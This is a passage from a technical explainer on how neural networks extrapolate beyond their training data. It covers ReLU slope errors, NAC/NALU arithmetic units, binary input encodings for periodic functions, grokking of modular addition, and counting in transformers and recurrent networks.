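N + 1 is a straight line too, but the inputs 0 to 98 don't meet the theorem's conditions, because they cover only the positive direction and the rule has a constant. Subtracting the average input from each input and the average answer from each answer, a common preparation step, removes both problems. The average input is 49 and the average answer is 50, so the inputs now run from −49 to 49. Input N becomes N − 49, and its answer becomes N + 1 − 50, which is also N − 49. The network only has to copy its input, because the difference between the two averages accounts for the "+1".

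Xu and colleagues prove a stronger result for this case. An idealized network with d inputs learns a linear rule exactly from 2d well-chosen examples, one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes. The pairs for −49 and 49 would therefore be enough here, because the proof gives the hidden units no constants. With one input, such a network can only produce two straight lines that meet at 0, and one example on each side determines both.

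A real network will usually end up with a slope that is slightly off. Suppose it answers exactly 99 for 98 and continues with a slope of 0.99:

output = 99 + 0.99 × (N − 98)

The error is 0.01 × (N − 98), which is about 9 at N = 1,000. If the experimenter rounds the output to the nearest whole number, the answers stay correct until the error reaches 0.5, at N = 148.

| Slope | Answers go wrong from about | Error at 1,000 | Error at 1,000,000 |
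|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 103 | 90 | 99,990 |
| 0.99 | 148 | 9 | 9,999 |
| 0.999 | 598 | 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.9999 | 5,098 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 1 | never | 0 | 0 |

With more accurate training, the first wrong answer occurs at a larger number, but only a slope of exactly 1 prevents wrong answers altogether. A network can have perfect training accuracy without having that slope. If the slope is 0.99 over the last ten training numbers, the outputs there are off by at most 0.1 and still round to the correct answers. Training also corrects such small errors slowly, because the gradient of the squared error shrinks in proportion to the error.

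Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) claim in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalizes outside its training data only if it computes a rule with the same structure as the process that produced the data, rather than an approximation of that process. A ReLU network computes straight pieces joined at bends, so it can represent N + 1 exactly but can only approximate x².

The approximation is imperfect even inside the trained range. Over an interval of width h, the best straight piece differs from x² by up to h²/8. Eleven equal pieces could have kept the error to about 0.026 for x between −1 and 4, but a network with ten hidden units trained on that range was off by up to 0.27. More data mainly helps training put the bends in better places. In another experiment, a network with twelve hidden units used ten bends after training on 5 examples and twelve after training on 150, while its error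 fell from 0.399 to 0.052. Outside the trained range, there are no examples to help place the bends, and the last straight piece continues forever.

They also warn against assuming that ReLU results carry over to smooth activation functions. Their network with GELU, a common smooth activation, diverged from the target on both sides of the trained range, even though GELU rises on the positive side and flattens toward 0 on the negative side. This is probably because a negative input weight mirrors the function, so the network has units that rise in each direction.

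The criterion is useful for sorting target functions before training; for example, N + 1 passes and x² fails. It is less useful for judging a particular trained network. Trask and colleagues' ReLU networks could have represented copying exactly, but on average they did not. Applied to such a network after training, the criterion amounts to little more than the claim that a network is correct on every input if it computes the right function.

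### Building the operation in

Rocha and colleagues accept that people supply the structure in every known case of exact extrapolation. They reply that the same is true of symbolic programs, and that approaches differ mainly in how visible this dependence on people is. Trask and colleagues' own remedy for the copying failure also relies on structure that people supplied.

Their first design, the neural accumulator (NAC), is a layer of weighted sums without constants or an activation function. Each weight is

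tanh(a) × sigmoid(b)

where a and b are the trained numbers. The product always lies between −1 and 1, and large values of a and b push it toward −1, 0 or 1. The layer therefore tends to add and subtract its inputs rather than rescale them. To compute N + 1 it would need a second input fixed at 1. In exact arithmetic the weights only approach 1 and never reach it, so the errors in the slope table would still apply, though they can be extremely small.

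The second design, the neural arithmetic logic unit (NALU), adds a branch that applies the same weights to the logarithms of the inputs and then undoes the logarithm. Adding log 3 and log 5 gives log 15, so this branch multiplies, and with negative weights it divides. A trained gate mixes the two branches. The logarithm branch discards signs, so on its own it would compute −2 times 3 as 6.

In the main test, a network received 100 numbers and had to add up two fixed stretches of them, a and b, then combine the two sums. The table gives the error on sums or results larger than any in training, on a scale where an untrained network scores 100.

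| Target | ReLU6 | ReLU | No activation | NAC | NALU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a − b | 29.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| a × b | 10.1 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
| a / b | 37.2 | 17.5 | 52.3 | 61.3 | 0.7 |
| √a | 10.3 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |

Trask and colleagues use ReLU6 as the baseline in their main text because it did best on held-out data inside the range. Outside the range, this choice makes ordinary networks look worse than they are, because ReLU6 stops at 6 and can't follow a growing sum. The ordinary ReLU network in their appendix extrapolates addition almost perfectly. The NALU does have an advantage on multiplication and division, but when the numbers arrived one step at a time, its error on division was more than ten times that of an untrained network. Trask and colleagues explain that dividing by a very small number magnifies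 any slight drift.

The units did not solve the problem in every task. With a NAC, the agent on the grid arrived on time when the target was step 19 or earlier, but it never arrived when the target was beyond 20. In another task, a recurrent network learned to convert number words into numbers up to 1,000. After training on 169 examples, it was off by 29 on average on new ones. Adding a NALU reduced this error to 0.4, but adding a NAC raised it to 114.

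Xu and colleagues describe the NALU as one case of a general recipe, which is to put the nonlinear steps into the architecture or the inputs so that the trained parts only have to be linear. For instance, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network of roads repeatedly computes

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

If the designer builds in the minimum, the trained parts only have to add. Such networks extrapolated to longer roads and larger maps, while networks that summed over neighbours did not. In another test, on bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues replaced blank inputs with each neighbour's mass times its displacement, divided by the distance cubed, and predictions for new masses and distances improved. The new inputs are Newton's formula for the pull of each body, apart from a constant factor,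 although they contain no information that the old inputs lacked, as Xu and colleagues point out. They acknowledge that finding the right nonlinear step often takes expert knowledge or a long search.

### Sine waves and their twins

For the sine, the corresponding step is to replace x with sin x and cos x, which let Aguilar and colleagues' network extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues argue that some choice of this kind is unavoidable. They compare the sine with the polynomial

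x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

The polynomial and the sine differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, the training range. At 2π the sine is 0 but the polynomial is about 11.9, and at 3π the polynomial is about 796.

They prove a limit on how well any method can tell two such functions apart from noisy data. Let n be the number of measurements, σ the typical size of the noise and ε the typical gap between the functions inside the window. For at least one of the two functions, the method names the right one with a probability of at most

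Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For evenly spread measurements in this window, ε is about 0.00145. With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 measurements the limit is 59%, and a coin toss gives 50%. Reaching 95% would take more than 50,000 measurements. Just outside the window the functions separate quickly. At x = 4.5 they are 0.34 apart, and one measurement there is enough for 95%. Aguilar and colleagues accordingly recommend collecting data just past the boundary.

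The paper's own experiment had no noise, so the data did in principle determine the function. The network that received plain x still failed on both the polynomial and the sine. On the polynomial, its error outside the window was 100.5%. The network had tanh units, and its output levelled off similarly in both cases instead of following either function.

Aguilar and colleagues accept that sin x and cos x give the network the answer. They describe the choice of inputs and model type as an assumption about the process behind the data, one that the training window alone often can't justify. The assumption may come from domain knowledge, the architecture or earlier training, and it can be wrong. If the polynomial had been the true continuation, the network that received sin x and cos x would have been off by 99.8%.

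Even a correct assumption about the inputs may not be enough for a network to predict values beyond its trained range. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are both 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and stay close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Taking the logarithm of both input and output turns x² into a straight line with a slope of 2. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of noisy examples between 1 and 2 had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10. A neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83%, compared with 85% for one trained on the plain numbers.

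The pair (sin x, cos x) is the same for x and x + 2π, so every new input coincides with one from the trained range. Taking logarithms brings the new inputs closer to the trained range but still leaves them outside it. The logarithms ran from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.3 in testing.

### Binary digits as input

Supplying sin x and cos x as inputs requires knowing beforehand how often the wave repeats. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues, 2025) reports an encoding that does not require this. Normalized base-2 encoding (NB2E) scales the input to a number between 0 and 1 and writes it as a binary fraction, with one input unit per digit. For example, 0.8125 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16, so its digits are 1101.

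The network had five hidden layers of 512 units. It was trained on about 7,000 random points below 0.7 and tested between 0.7 and 1. NB2E was compared with plain numbers and with a Fourier encoding, which gives the network sines and cosines that repeat 1, 2, 4, 8 and more times over the range. A network that always predicted the average would have an error of 1.

| Cycles of the sine between 0 and 1 | NB2E | Fourier | Plain number |
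|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 22.63 | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| 17 | 0.293 | 0.353 | 0.990 |

The last column is weak evidence about extrapolation, because the networks with plain inputs did not fit the training data either. With 22.63 cycles, NB2E also worked on square and sawtooth waves. Its results on triangle waves varied between runs, with errors from 0.03 to 0.50.

For a wave with 24 cycles, the binary encoding nearly provides the answer. Adding 1/2 to a number below 1/2 changes only its first binary digit, so a network that ignores this digit gives the same output for 0.8 as for 0.3, which is in the trained range. That output is right because the two points are exactly 12 cycles apart, where the wave has the same height. The same reasoning applies to any even number of cycles. It also applies to the Fourier encoding, because adding 1/2 changes only the slowest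 sine and cosine.

Powell and colleagues consider whether the network could simply copy the earlier wave, and they answer with a wave that has 22.63 cycles over the full range. Half the range then holds about 11.3 cycles, so a copy would be badly out of step, with an error of 1.66. The NB2E network had an error of 0.018, so it must have done something else, but they state that they do not know what.

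The training data contain the necessary information. Inputs from 0.5 to 0.7 have the same later digits as inputs from 0 to 0.2, and comparing the two shows that changing the first digit to 1 moves the wave forward by 11.3 cycles. A network that learned this as a general shift could apply it to the wave between 0.2 and 0.5 to get the wave between 0.7 and 1. The idea that the networks do this is conjecture, and the result for 17 cycles counts against it. In that case the shift is a whole number of cycles plus a half, so a network would only have to reverse the sign of the sine, but the networks did worse.

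The predictions failed when training stopped at 0.5 or earlier, because the first digit was then 0 in every example and its weights stayed untrained. The same was true of the last digit in Marcus's even numbers. With training up to 0.5, the error was 1.65, almost exactly that of the shifted copy. With training up to 0.7, every digit had been both 0 and 1, so the test inputs were inside Marcus's training space even though their values were beyond the trained range.

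The digits of the code are also periodic. The first switches on once over the range, the second twice and the third four times. Powell and colleagues tested only periodic targets, not a straight line such as N + 1. The network also cannot predict past 1, where the digits run out. To forecast two years from ten years of data, the user divides the times by twelve years, so that the known data end at about 0.83. This scale also sets the number of cycles in the range. A user who knows the period can choose a scale that gives an even number of cycles, but this builds the answer into the network's input. Without knowing the period, the user may choose a scale that gives close to 17.2 cycles, where the error was about 0.9.

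## Filling in missing entries of a modular addition table

Modular addition also repeats, but small networks can learn its period from examples, even when the input encoding doesn't put the numbers in any order. As with adding hours on a clock, counting starts again from 0 whenever a sum reaches a fixed number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 12, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. All the sums for one modulus fit into a square table, with a row for each first number and a column for each second number.

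In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such tables and tested them on the rest. A transformer, the network design behind current language models, takes a sequence of symbols and combines information from different positions through a mechanism called attention. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, as in a one-hot code.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on a random half of the table. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only at about step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this late generalization "grokking", after a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for complete understanding. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, they discovered it when a team member went on vacation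 and forgot to stop a run. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reproduces the delay for addition, again with a modulus of 97 and half of the table.

Generalization doesn't require the long delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains networks on only 20% of the addition table to produce the delay, because networks trained on larger shares generalize without it. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) produces or removes the delay with the same network and data by changing only the scale of the starting weights. For the comparison with the successor task, it matters only that test accuracy eventually reaches 100%.

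Most of Power and colleagues' runs used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. On a table for combining reorderings of five objects, weight decay more than halved the number of training examples the network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point less raised the median number of steps by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplied the training time by five to eight.

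### One missing entry

Here is the addition table modulo 5 without the entry for 1 + 2.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The row for 1 is the rule "add one", except that 4 goes back to 0. The one-hot successor network was trained on only this row of a much larger table, so a missing answer could be inferred only by elimination.

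The full table contains more evidence about 1 + 2. If the order of the numbers doesn't matter, 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 = 3. Regrouping gives the same answer: 3 + 3 = 1, so 1 + 2 = (3 + 3) + 2 = 3 + (3 + 2) = 3 + 0 = 3.

In a random half of the table modulo 97, each number also appears on average in about 48 equations as the first number, 48 as the second and 48 as the answer. Removing one entry therefore leaves no weight untrained and no answer without examples. In Marcus's terms, the missing entry is inside the training space. Swapping the labels of two answers would also contradict the training data, unlike swapping 48 and 73 in the successor task. For example, swapping answers 3 and 4 would turn 0 + 3 = 3 into 0 + 3 = 4.

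Commutativity, the rule that a + b equals b + a, can't by itself explain the success. When training covers a random half of the table, the mirror image of a missing entry is in the training data only half the time. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) includes each pair in only one order, which removes this help and leaves 703 equations for a modulus of 37. A two-layer network still groks on this data. Commutativity does make the task easier, and Power and colleagues found that commutative operations tended to need less data than similar non-commutative ones.

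### Numbers as angles

The regularities in the table have a geometric form. Suppose a network gives each number an angle, and each answer corresponds to one sum of two angles. Equations with the same answer must then have the same sum, give or take full turns:

- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are both 2, so the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 0 to 1.
- 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 are both 4, so the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 1 to 2.
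- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 are both 4, so the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 0 to 1.
- 0 + 0 and 1 + 4 are both 0, so the step from 4 back to 0 equals the step from 0 to 1.

All five steps are equal and lead back to the start, so together they make a whole number of full turns. Each step must be 72° or a multiple of it, since a step of 0° would put all the numbers in the same place. The numbers therefore sit evenly around a circle, although the input code does not arrange them in one. None of these equations contains 1 + 2 or 2 + 1, but they imply that 1 + 2 has the same sum as 0 + 3, which the table lists as 3.

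*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) uses constraints like these in a theory of how training changes the embedding, the list of numbers a network learns for each symbol. When two equations have the same answer, training moves the embeddings toward positions where the two sums of embeddings match. The theory predicts that learning requires a minimum amount of data and gets faster as data increases beyond that minimum. Training times in real networks follow the predicted trend.

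In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the weights of a one-layer transformer to see whether a trained network actually uses angles. The transformer took one-hot inputs and trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. They found that the network works in three steps.

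1. The embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that says how many turns the numbers 0 to 112 make around the circle.
2. Attention and the hidden layer multiply these coordinates to add the angles: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a total proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

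With a modulus of 5 and k = 1, the number 1 is at 72° and 2 is at 144°. The angles add up to 216°, which is the position of 3. Each answer's score is the cosine of the angle between its position and 216°, so answer 3 gets cos 0° = 1, answers 2 and 4 get cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and answers 0 and 1 get cos 144° ≈ −0.81.

With 113 numbers, one circle doesn't separate the answers well. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets a total of 0.998. For k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two totals rules it out. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

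The case for this account is strong because Nanda and colleagues also tested it by altering the network. Keeping only the ten directions of hidden activity that carry the five sines and cosines halved the loss. Removing only those ten directions made the network do worse than one that gives every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, learned the same method with three or four other circles.

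Other networks may combine the angles differently, though the number of methods is still in dispute. Quanta Magazine describes a "pizza" method found at MIT, which uses the line halfway between the two angles instead of their sum. About 40% of the solutions in the MIT study were versions of one method or the other, and the researchers could not decipher the rest. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) mentions a later claim that multilayer perceptrons and transformers all share a single abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after several divisions.

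### Why memorizing gives way to the circle

Nanda and colleagues tracked the circles during training by measuring the loss after removing either the circles or everything else from the network's output. The network memorized the training equations in the first 1,400 passes. From 1,400 to 9,400 the circles grew, while training and test loss hardly changed. From 9,400 to 14,000 the network lost its memorized solution and test loss dropped. The circles had therefore been growing gradually for thousands of passes before test accuracy suddenly rose.

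Weight decay probably drives this process. Memorizing takes additional weight for every equation, while the circles take a fixed amount for the whole table. Once both give the right answers, shrinking the weights favours the circles. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Varma and colleagues used this explanation to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when its training continues on too few examples. They then confirmed the prediction, which is better evidence than an explanation after the fact.

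Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other restraint on the weights, but Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay. The two results need not conflict, because Power and colleagues trained for much longer and probably updated the weights after small batches of examples, which adds noise that can have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

The right kind of weight decay also depends on the architecture. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a multilayer perceptron with 24 hidden units on addition modulo 67. When the one-hot inputs were connected directly to the hidden layer, and the hidden layer directly to the outputs, the network did not generalize even with weight decay. It generalized only after they split at least one of the two weight matrices into the product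 of an embedding and a second matrix. The circular solution has large weights when the two factors are multiplied out, so shrinking the direct weights doesn't favour it. Shrinking the factors separately favours solutions that use few directions, and each circle needs only two.

So the one-hot successor network might not have generalized even if it had also been trained on the rest of the table. Suitable weights do exist. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) lists exact constructions for one-hot networks with the activation function x².

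A network can also learn the rule and some exceptions together. Power and colleagues put wrong answers in up to 1,000 training equations, and the networks learned the wrong answers too, with little effect on test accuracy. By contrast, Quanta Magazine reports a University of Maryland experiment in which a network gave the right answers even for the corrupted entries once it had grokked.

### When the rest of the table is not enough

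If only a very small share of the entries is given, no learner can determine the rest of the table from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of three equations modulo 5: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. No two of these equations have the same answer, so they don't constrain the angles, and 5²² different tables agree with them.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, found that the share of the table a network needs to train on fell from 33% for a modulus of 47 to 20% for a modulus of 211. The number of examples per symbol rose, however, from about 16 (33% of a row of 47) to about 42 (20% of a row of 211).

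They also tested whether the network depends on the usual order of the numbers. They shuffled the rows, columns and answer symbols of the addition table modulo 97, which makes it look random but leaves its structure intact. In all 30 runs, the network memorized the training entries and then generalized, with a median test accuracy of 100%. In another 24 runs, they used tables without this structure, though each symbol still appeared once in every row and column. These networks learned their training entries but scored below 0.14% on the rest, where guessing would give about 1%.

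The score is probably below chance for much the same reason as in the successor task. An answer that already appears in the same row or column is always wrong for the missing entry, but training has made the network more likely to give those answers for that row or column. No other method would have done well either. Gu and colleagues prove that, given a fixed share of the entries in a random table of this type, the chance that any learner reaches a given accuracy shrinks to 0 as the table grows.

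A network can also learn part of a pattern. In tables with 64 symbols, Gu and colleagues divided the answers into two halves by a regular rule and arranged them randomly within each half. Networks put more than 98% of test answers in the correct half, but their exact answers were no more accurate than chance.

More data can make the task harder for some learners. In *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026) studied kernel machines, which predict an answer from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Their version also learns which features should count toward similarity. It got the other half of the addition table modulo 61 right after training on a random half, but when it was trained on every entry except one, it got the missing entry wrong.

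They withheld whole diagonals to find out why. With 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on missing, test accuracy was 0%. Removing one more random entry raised it to 98% for one type of kernel, while another type needed 200 removals to reach 91%. When only the diagonal is missing, the training data still contains b + a for every a + b, and the kernel machine learns little beyond swapping the two numbers. Swapping the numbers in 2 + 2 gives 2 + 2 again, so the swap can't supply the missing answer. Removing an extra random entry leaves its swapped version unpaired, and the kernel machine then has to learn more of the table's structure.

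The modulo 5 table above has the same problem. Replacing a + b with (b − 1) + (a + 1) never changes the sum, and it maps 1 + 2 to itself and every other entry to one in the training data. The missing answer can be deduced from the others, but a kernel machine of this type would probably get it wrong. Tomàs and colleagues didn't test neural networks and caution that other models may behave differently.

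### A missing symbol

Withholding a symbol from the modulo 5 table means removing its row, its column and every other entry where it is the answer. For the symbol 3, this removes 12 of the 25 entries. With a modulus of 97, withholding one symbol removes only 288 of 9,409 entries, or about 3%. Networks can still fill in that table when a random half of it is missing, but removing this 3% brings back the problem of the one-hot successor task.

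Nanda and colleagues' network receives each number only through its embedding. If a number never appears in a training equation, only weight decay changes its embedding, multiplying it by 0.999 at every step. After 10,000 steps, the embedding has shrunk to about 0.005% of its starting size. If 47 and 72 are both missing, their embeddings become practically identical, so the network gives the same answer to 47 + 5 as to 72 + 5. If the correct sum is also a withheld symbol, training has pushed its output unit down too, as in the successor task.

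A person who knew about the circle could place a single missing symbol, because the others leave only one gap. Two missing symbols leave two gaps, and nothing in the data shows which symbol belongs in which. In principle, one equation containing a missing symbol would be enough to place it. For example, if 3 is missing and 3 + 1 = 4, then the angle of 3 is the angle sum that produces the answer 4, minus the angle of 1. Gradient descent might still not find that position from one example.

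The claims above are arguments, not experimental results. Power and colleagues chose their training equations at random, which almost guarantees that every symbol appears in training, and nobody seems to have published a grokking experiment that leaves a symbol out.

What a network learns by grokking can carry over to a new operation on familiar symbols. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113, then froze them and trained only a new linear output layer on subtraction, using 60% of 6,328 pairs. On the remaining pairs, networks that had grokked addition did better than networks that had not. This carry-over is limited, because all the numbers were familiar and the output layer needed thousands of subtraction examples.

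The closest test of an untrained input comes from ordinary arithmetic with numbers written digit by digit. In *It Ain't That Bad* (2023), transformers trained on shorter numbers ignored the thousands digit when given one. They answered 1,054 for both 349 + 705 and 1,349 + 705.

Ignoring the extra digit is correct for some moduli. Modulo 100, both sums are 54, because only the last two digits matter, but modulo 97, the first sum is 17 and the second is 84. *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) shows theoretically, assuming unlimited training, that a transformer that has learned modular addition on numbers of a fixed length extends it to longer ones if the modulus divides a suitable power of ten, but has difficulty with moduli such as 97.

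## Counting and adding beyond the sizes seen in training

A person counts a row of objects by starting at one and applying the successor function once for each further object. Someone who can count 50 apples and knows that 51 follows 50 can count 51 apples. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) tested whether neural networks can do the same.

Each network received a row of identical letters and was trained to output the number of letters so far at every position. For "a a a a", the correct output was 1, 2, 3, 4. Training rows had 50 letters and test rows had 100. Each number had its own output unit, as in the one-hot successor network. The network did not receive its earlier answers as input, so it couldn't look up what follows "50".

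### What is new about the fifty-first letter

The answer for the fifty-first letter has never been a target, so training has pushed its output unit down. The letter's position is also new. Attention alone ignores the order of a sequence, so designers usually give a transformer a position code, a set of numbers that marks where each symbol stands. The code for position 51 would be untrained. The network has also never had to count a collection with a cardinality, or size, of 51.

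To study cardinality separately, Chang and Bisk numbered the positions in each row from a random starting point, which trained the codes for all the positions in the test. To train the number words, they first added the list of numbers from 1 to 100 to the training data. The transformers learned to recite the list perfectly but still got 0% of the counts above 50 right. Reciting only requires a link from each word to the next, and nothing connected those links with rows of letters.

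They then put a number word at the start of each row. If a row started with 30, the answers were 31, 32, 33 and so on. Training rows still had only 50 letters, but they started at different numbers, so the answers ran up to 100. The test rows were therefore new only in having more than 50 letters.

In other experiments, the networks counted modulo 10 or kept separate counts for ten different letters mixed in one row. No letter appeared more than ten times in the mixed rows, so the test rows were longer than the training rows but the counts were no larger. The table gives accuracy beyond the fiftieth position for four-layer networks.

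| Network | Count on from a given number | Count modulo 10 | Count ten letters separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no position code | 46% | 12% | 100% |
| Transformer, sine-wave code | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, learned code | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Transformer, position as one activity | 84% | 12% | 98% |
| Transformer, rotary code | 99% | 12% | 53% |
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% | 85% |
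| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Mamba | 98% | 17% | 97% |
| RWKV | 94% | 13% | 100% |

S4, Mamba and RWKV are newer recurrent designs that train faster. Each figure is from the best of five runs, measured at that run's best point, so it is an upper limit. The transformer that stored position as one activity reached 84% when counting on from a given number, but its median was 31%.

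Three transformers scored 100% on long rows when no count exceeded ten, but got only about half the answers right when the count passed 50, so row length alone is not the obstacle. Transformers could also learn to count to 100. When Chang and Bisk trained transformers to count a second letter, "b", up to 100, the four-layer networks got between 69% and 100% of the larger counts of "a" right.

The transformer with the rotary code, which represents the distance between two positions as an angle, looks like an exception. After training on 50 letters, it scored 99% on rows of 100 but only 22% on rows of 200. After training on 25 letters, it scored 84% on rows of 50, 31% on rows of 100 and 11% on rows of 200. Chang and Bisk know of no general method it could have learned.

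The same code fails at counting modulo 10 because it changes only how much weight attention gives to each position. If all the letters are identical, every weighted average of them is the same, so the network gives the same answer everywhere. Starting the row with a number word removes this problem.

In *Model Successor Functions*, Chang and Bisk (2025) cite the counting results as evidence that deep learning models do not make the inductive leap that children make. This describes most of the transformers, which still failed at unseen cardinalities after training on every number word and every position. The claim is too broad, though, because Chang and Bisk's own simple recurrent networks and LSTMs counted to 100 without a mistake.

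### Using one step many times

For each letter x, a simple recurrent network updates its hidden activities h as follows:

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

The network uses the same weights W and U and the same constants b at every letter, so if it has learned the right step from 50 letters, it can apply that step 100 times. A multilayer perceptron can't do this, because it has separate weights for each position. A transformer shares its weights across positions, but a position can build on results from earlier positions only in the next layer. A four-layer transformer therefore has four successive rounds of computation, however long the row is.

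Counting on from a given number suits a recurrent network particularly well. The hidden activities could represent the latest number, with each letter moving them on to the next one. Rows with different starting numbers would train every move from 1→2 to 99→100. The network could then count 80 letters from 10 by making 80 moves it had been trained on, without tracking how many letters it had counted. Chang and Bisk did not check whether their networks work this way, but it would explain why a single recurrent layer was enough. It would also mean that the networks could apply the successor function repeatedly up to 100 but not beyond, since they would not have learned a move from 100 to 101.

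A transformer has to count differently, and Chang and Bisk describe a method that uses averages to keep separate counts of ten letters. If a letter has appeared k times among the n letters so far, attention can produce k/n and 1/n, and later layers can work out k from these. When k is 10 and n is 100, the two averages are 0.1 and 0.01. In rows longer than 50, 1/n is smaller than any value seen in training, so the later layers have to extend a learned curve, as networks with plain-number inputs do. The results suggest that they can do this when the answer is at most ten.

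Chang and Bisk suspect that Mamba and RWKV do worse than older recurrent networks because they leave out the activation function σ between steps, which lets training process all positions at once. But S4 leaves it out too, and it counted modulo 10 perfectly. Multiplying by a matrix that turns the hidden activities by 36° brings them back to the start after ten letters, so σ isn't necessary for this task. RWKV instead keeps a fading average of the past. For identical letters, its first layer computes

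sₜ = d · sₜ₋₁ + c

with d between 0 and 1. This settles toward c/(1 − d) and never cycles, which is probably why RWKV scored only 13%.

### Why training may not find the step

The 2025 paper includes a case where recurrent networks do fail. Chang and Bisk trained them to recognize balanced brackets, such as "(())", where every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. This string has a depth of 2, because at most two brackets are open at once. The networks did not learn the simple rule that works at any depth, which is to add 1 for each "(", subtract 1 for each ")", and accept the string if the total ends at 0 and never drops below it.

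| Greatest depth in training | Accuracy at depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 57% | 54% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Networks trained on strings of up to 20 symbols scored 100% on strings of 40 and 60 symbols at depths seen in training, so length wasn't the problem. Training on depths 1 to 4 in stages didn't help much. Accuracy at depth 5 was only 60%, and guessing between yes and no would score about 50%.

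Chang and Bisk's explanation is that a network trained to depth 2 only has to distinguish between zero, one and two open brackets. It can learn a separate hidden pattern for each number and the transitions between them. Because those patterns already fit the training data, gradient descent doesn't push the network to replace them with a general count, and the network has no pattern for three. In the letter task, by contrast, every number up to 100 had been an answer in training.

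Chang and Bisk propose learning how to change the solution for one nesting depth into the solution for the next, a change they call a model successor. They extracted the rules that the trained networks followed, such as "in state s, an opening bracket leads to state k". Another small recurrent network learned to write the two extra rules that each new depth requires. After training on the steps from depth 1 to depth 4, it wrote correct rules up to depth 52, where they ran out of letters for naming states.

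The way the rules are written makes this task much easier. Only the deepest state lacks a rule for an opening bracket, and a ready-made symbol stands for the new state, so the network just has to find the deepest state and copy its name into a fixed pattern.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) compared architectures more broadly in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, and the networks had to judge whether a string belonged to it. For each of 18 languages, the researchers trained networks of about 64,000 weights on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. This table gives the average accuracy of ten runs, with the best of 40 other runs in brackets. For those 40, the researchers used strings of up to 80 symbols to guide training and choose among its results.

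| Strings in the language | Transformer | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd number of 1s | 56% (60%) | 71% (100%) | 90% (100%) |
| Correct arithmetic modulo 5 | 69% (88%) | 100% (100%) | 98% (100%) |
| More 1s than 0s | 97% (100%) | 90% (95%) | 95% (100%) |
| Correct binary sums | 64% (88%) | 74% (92%) | 74% (92%) |

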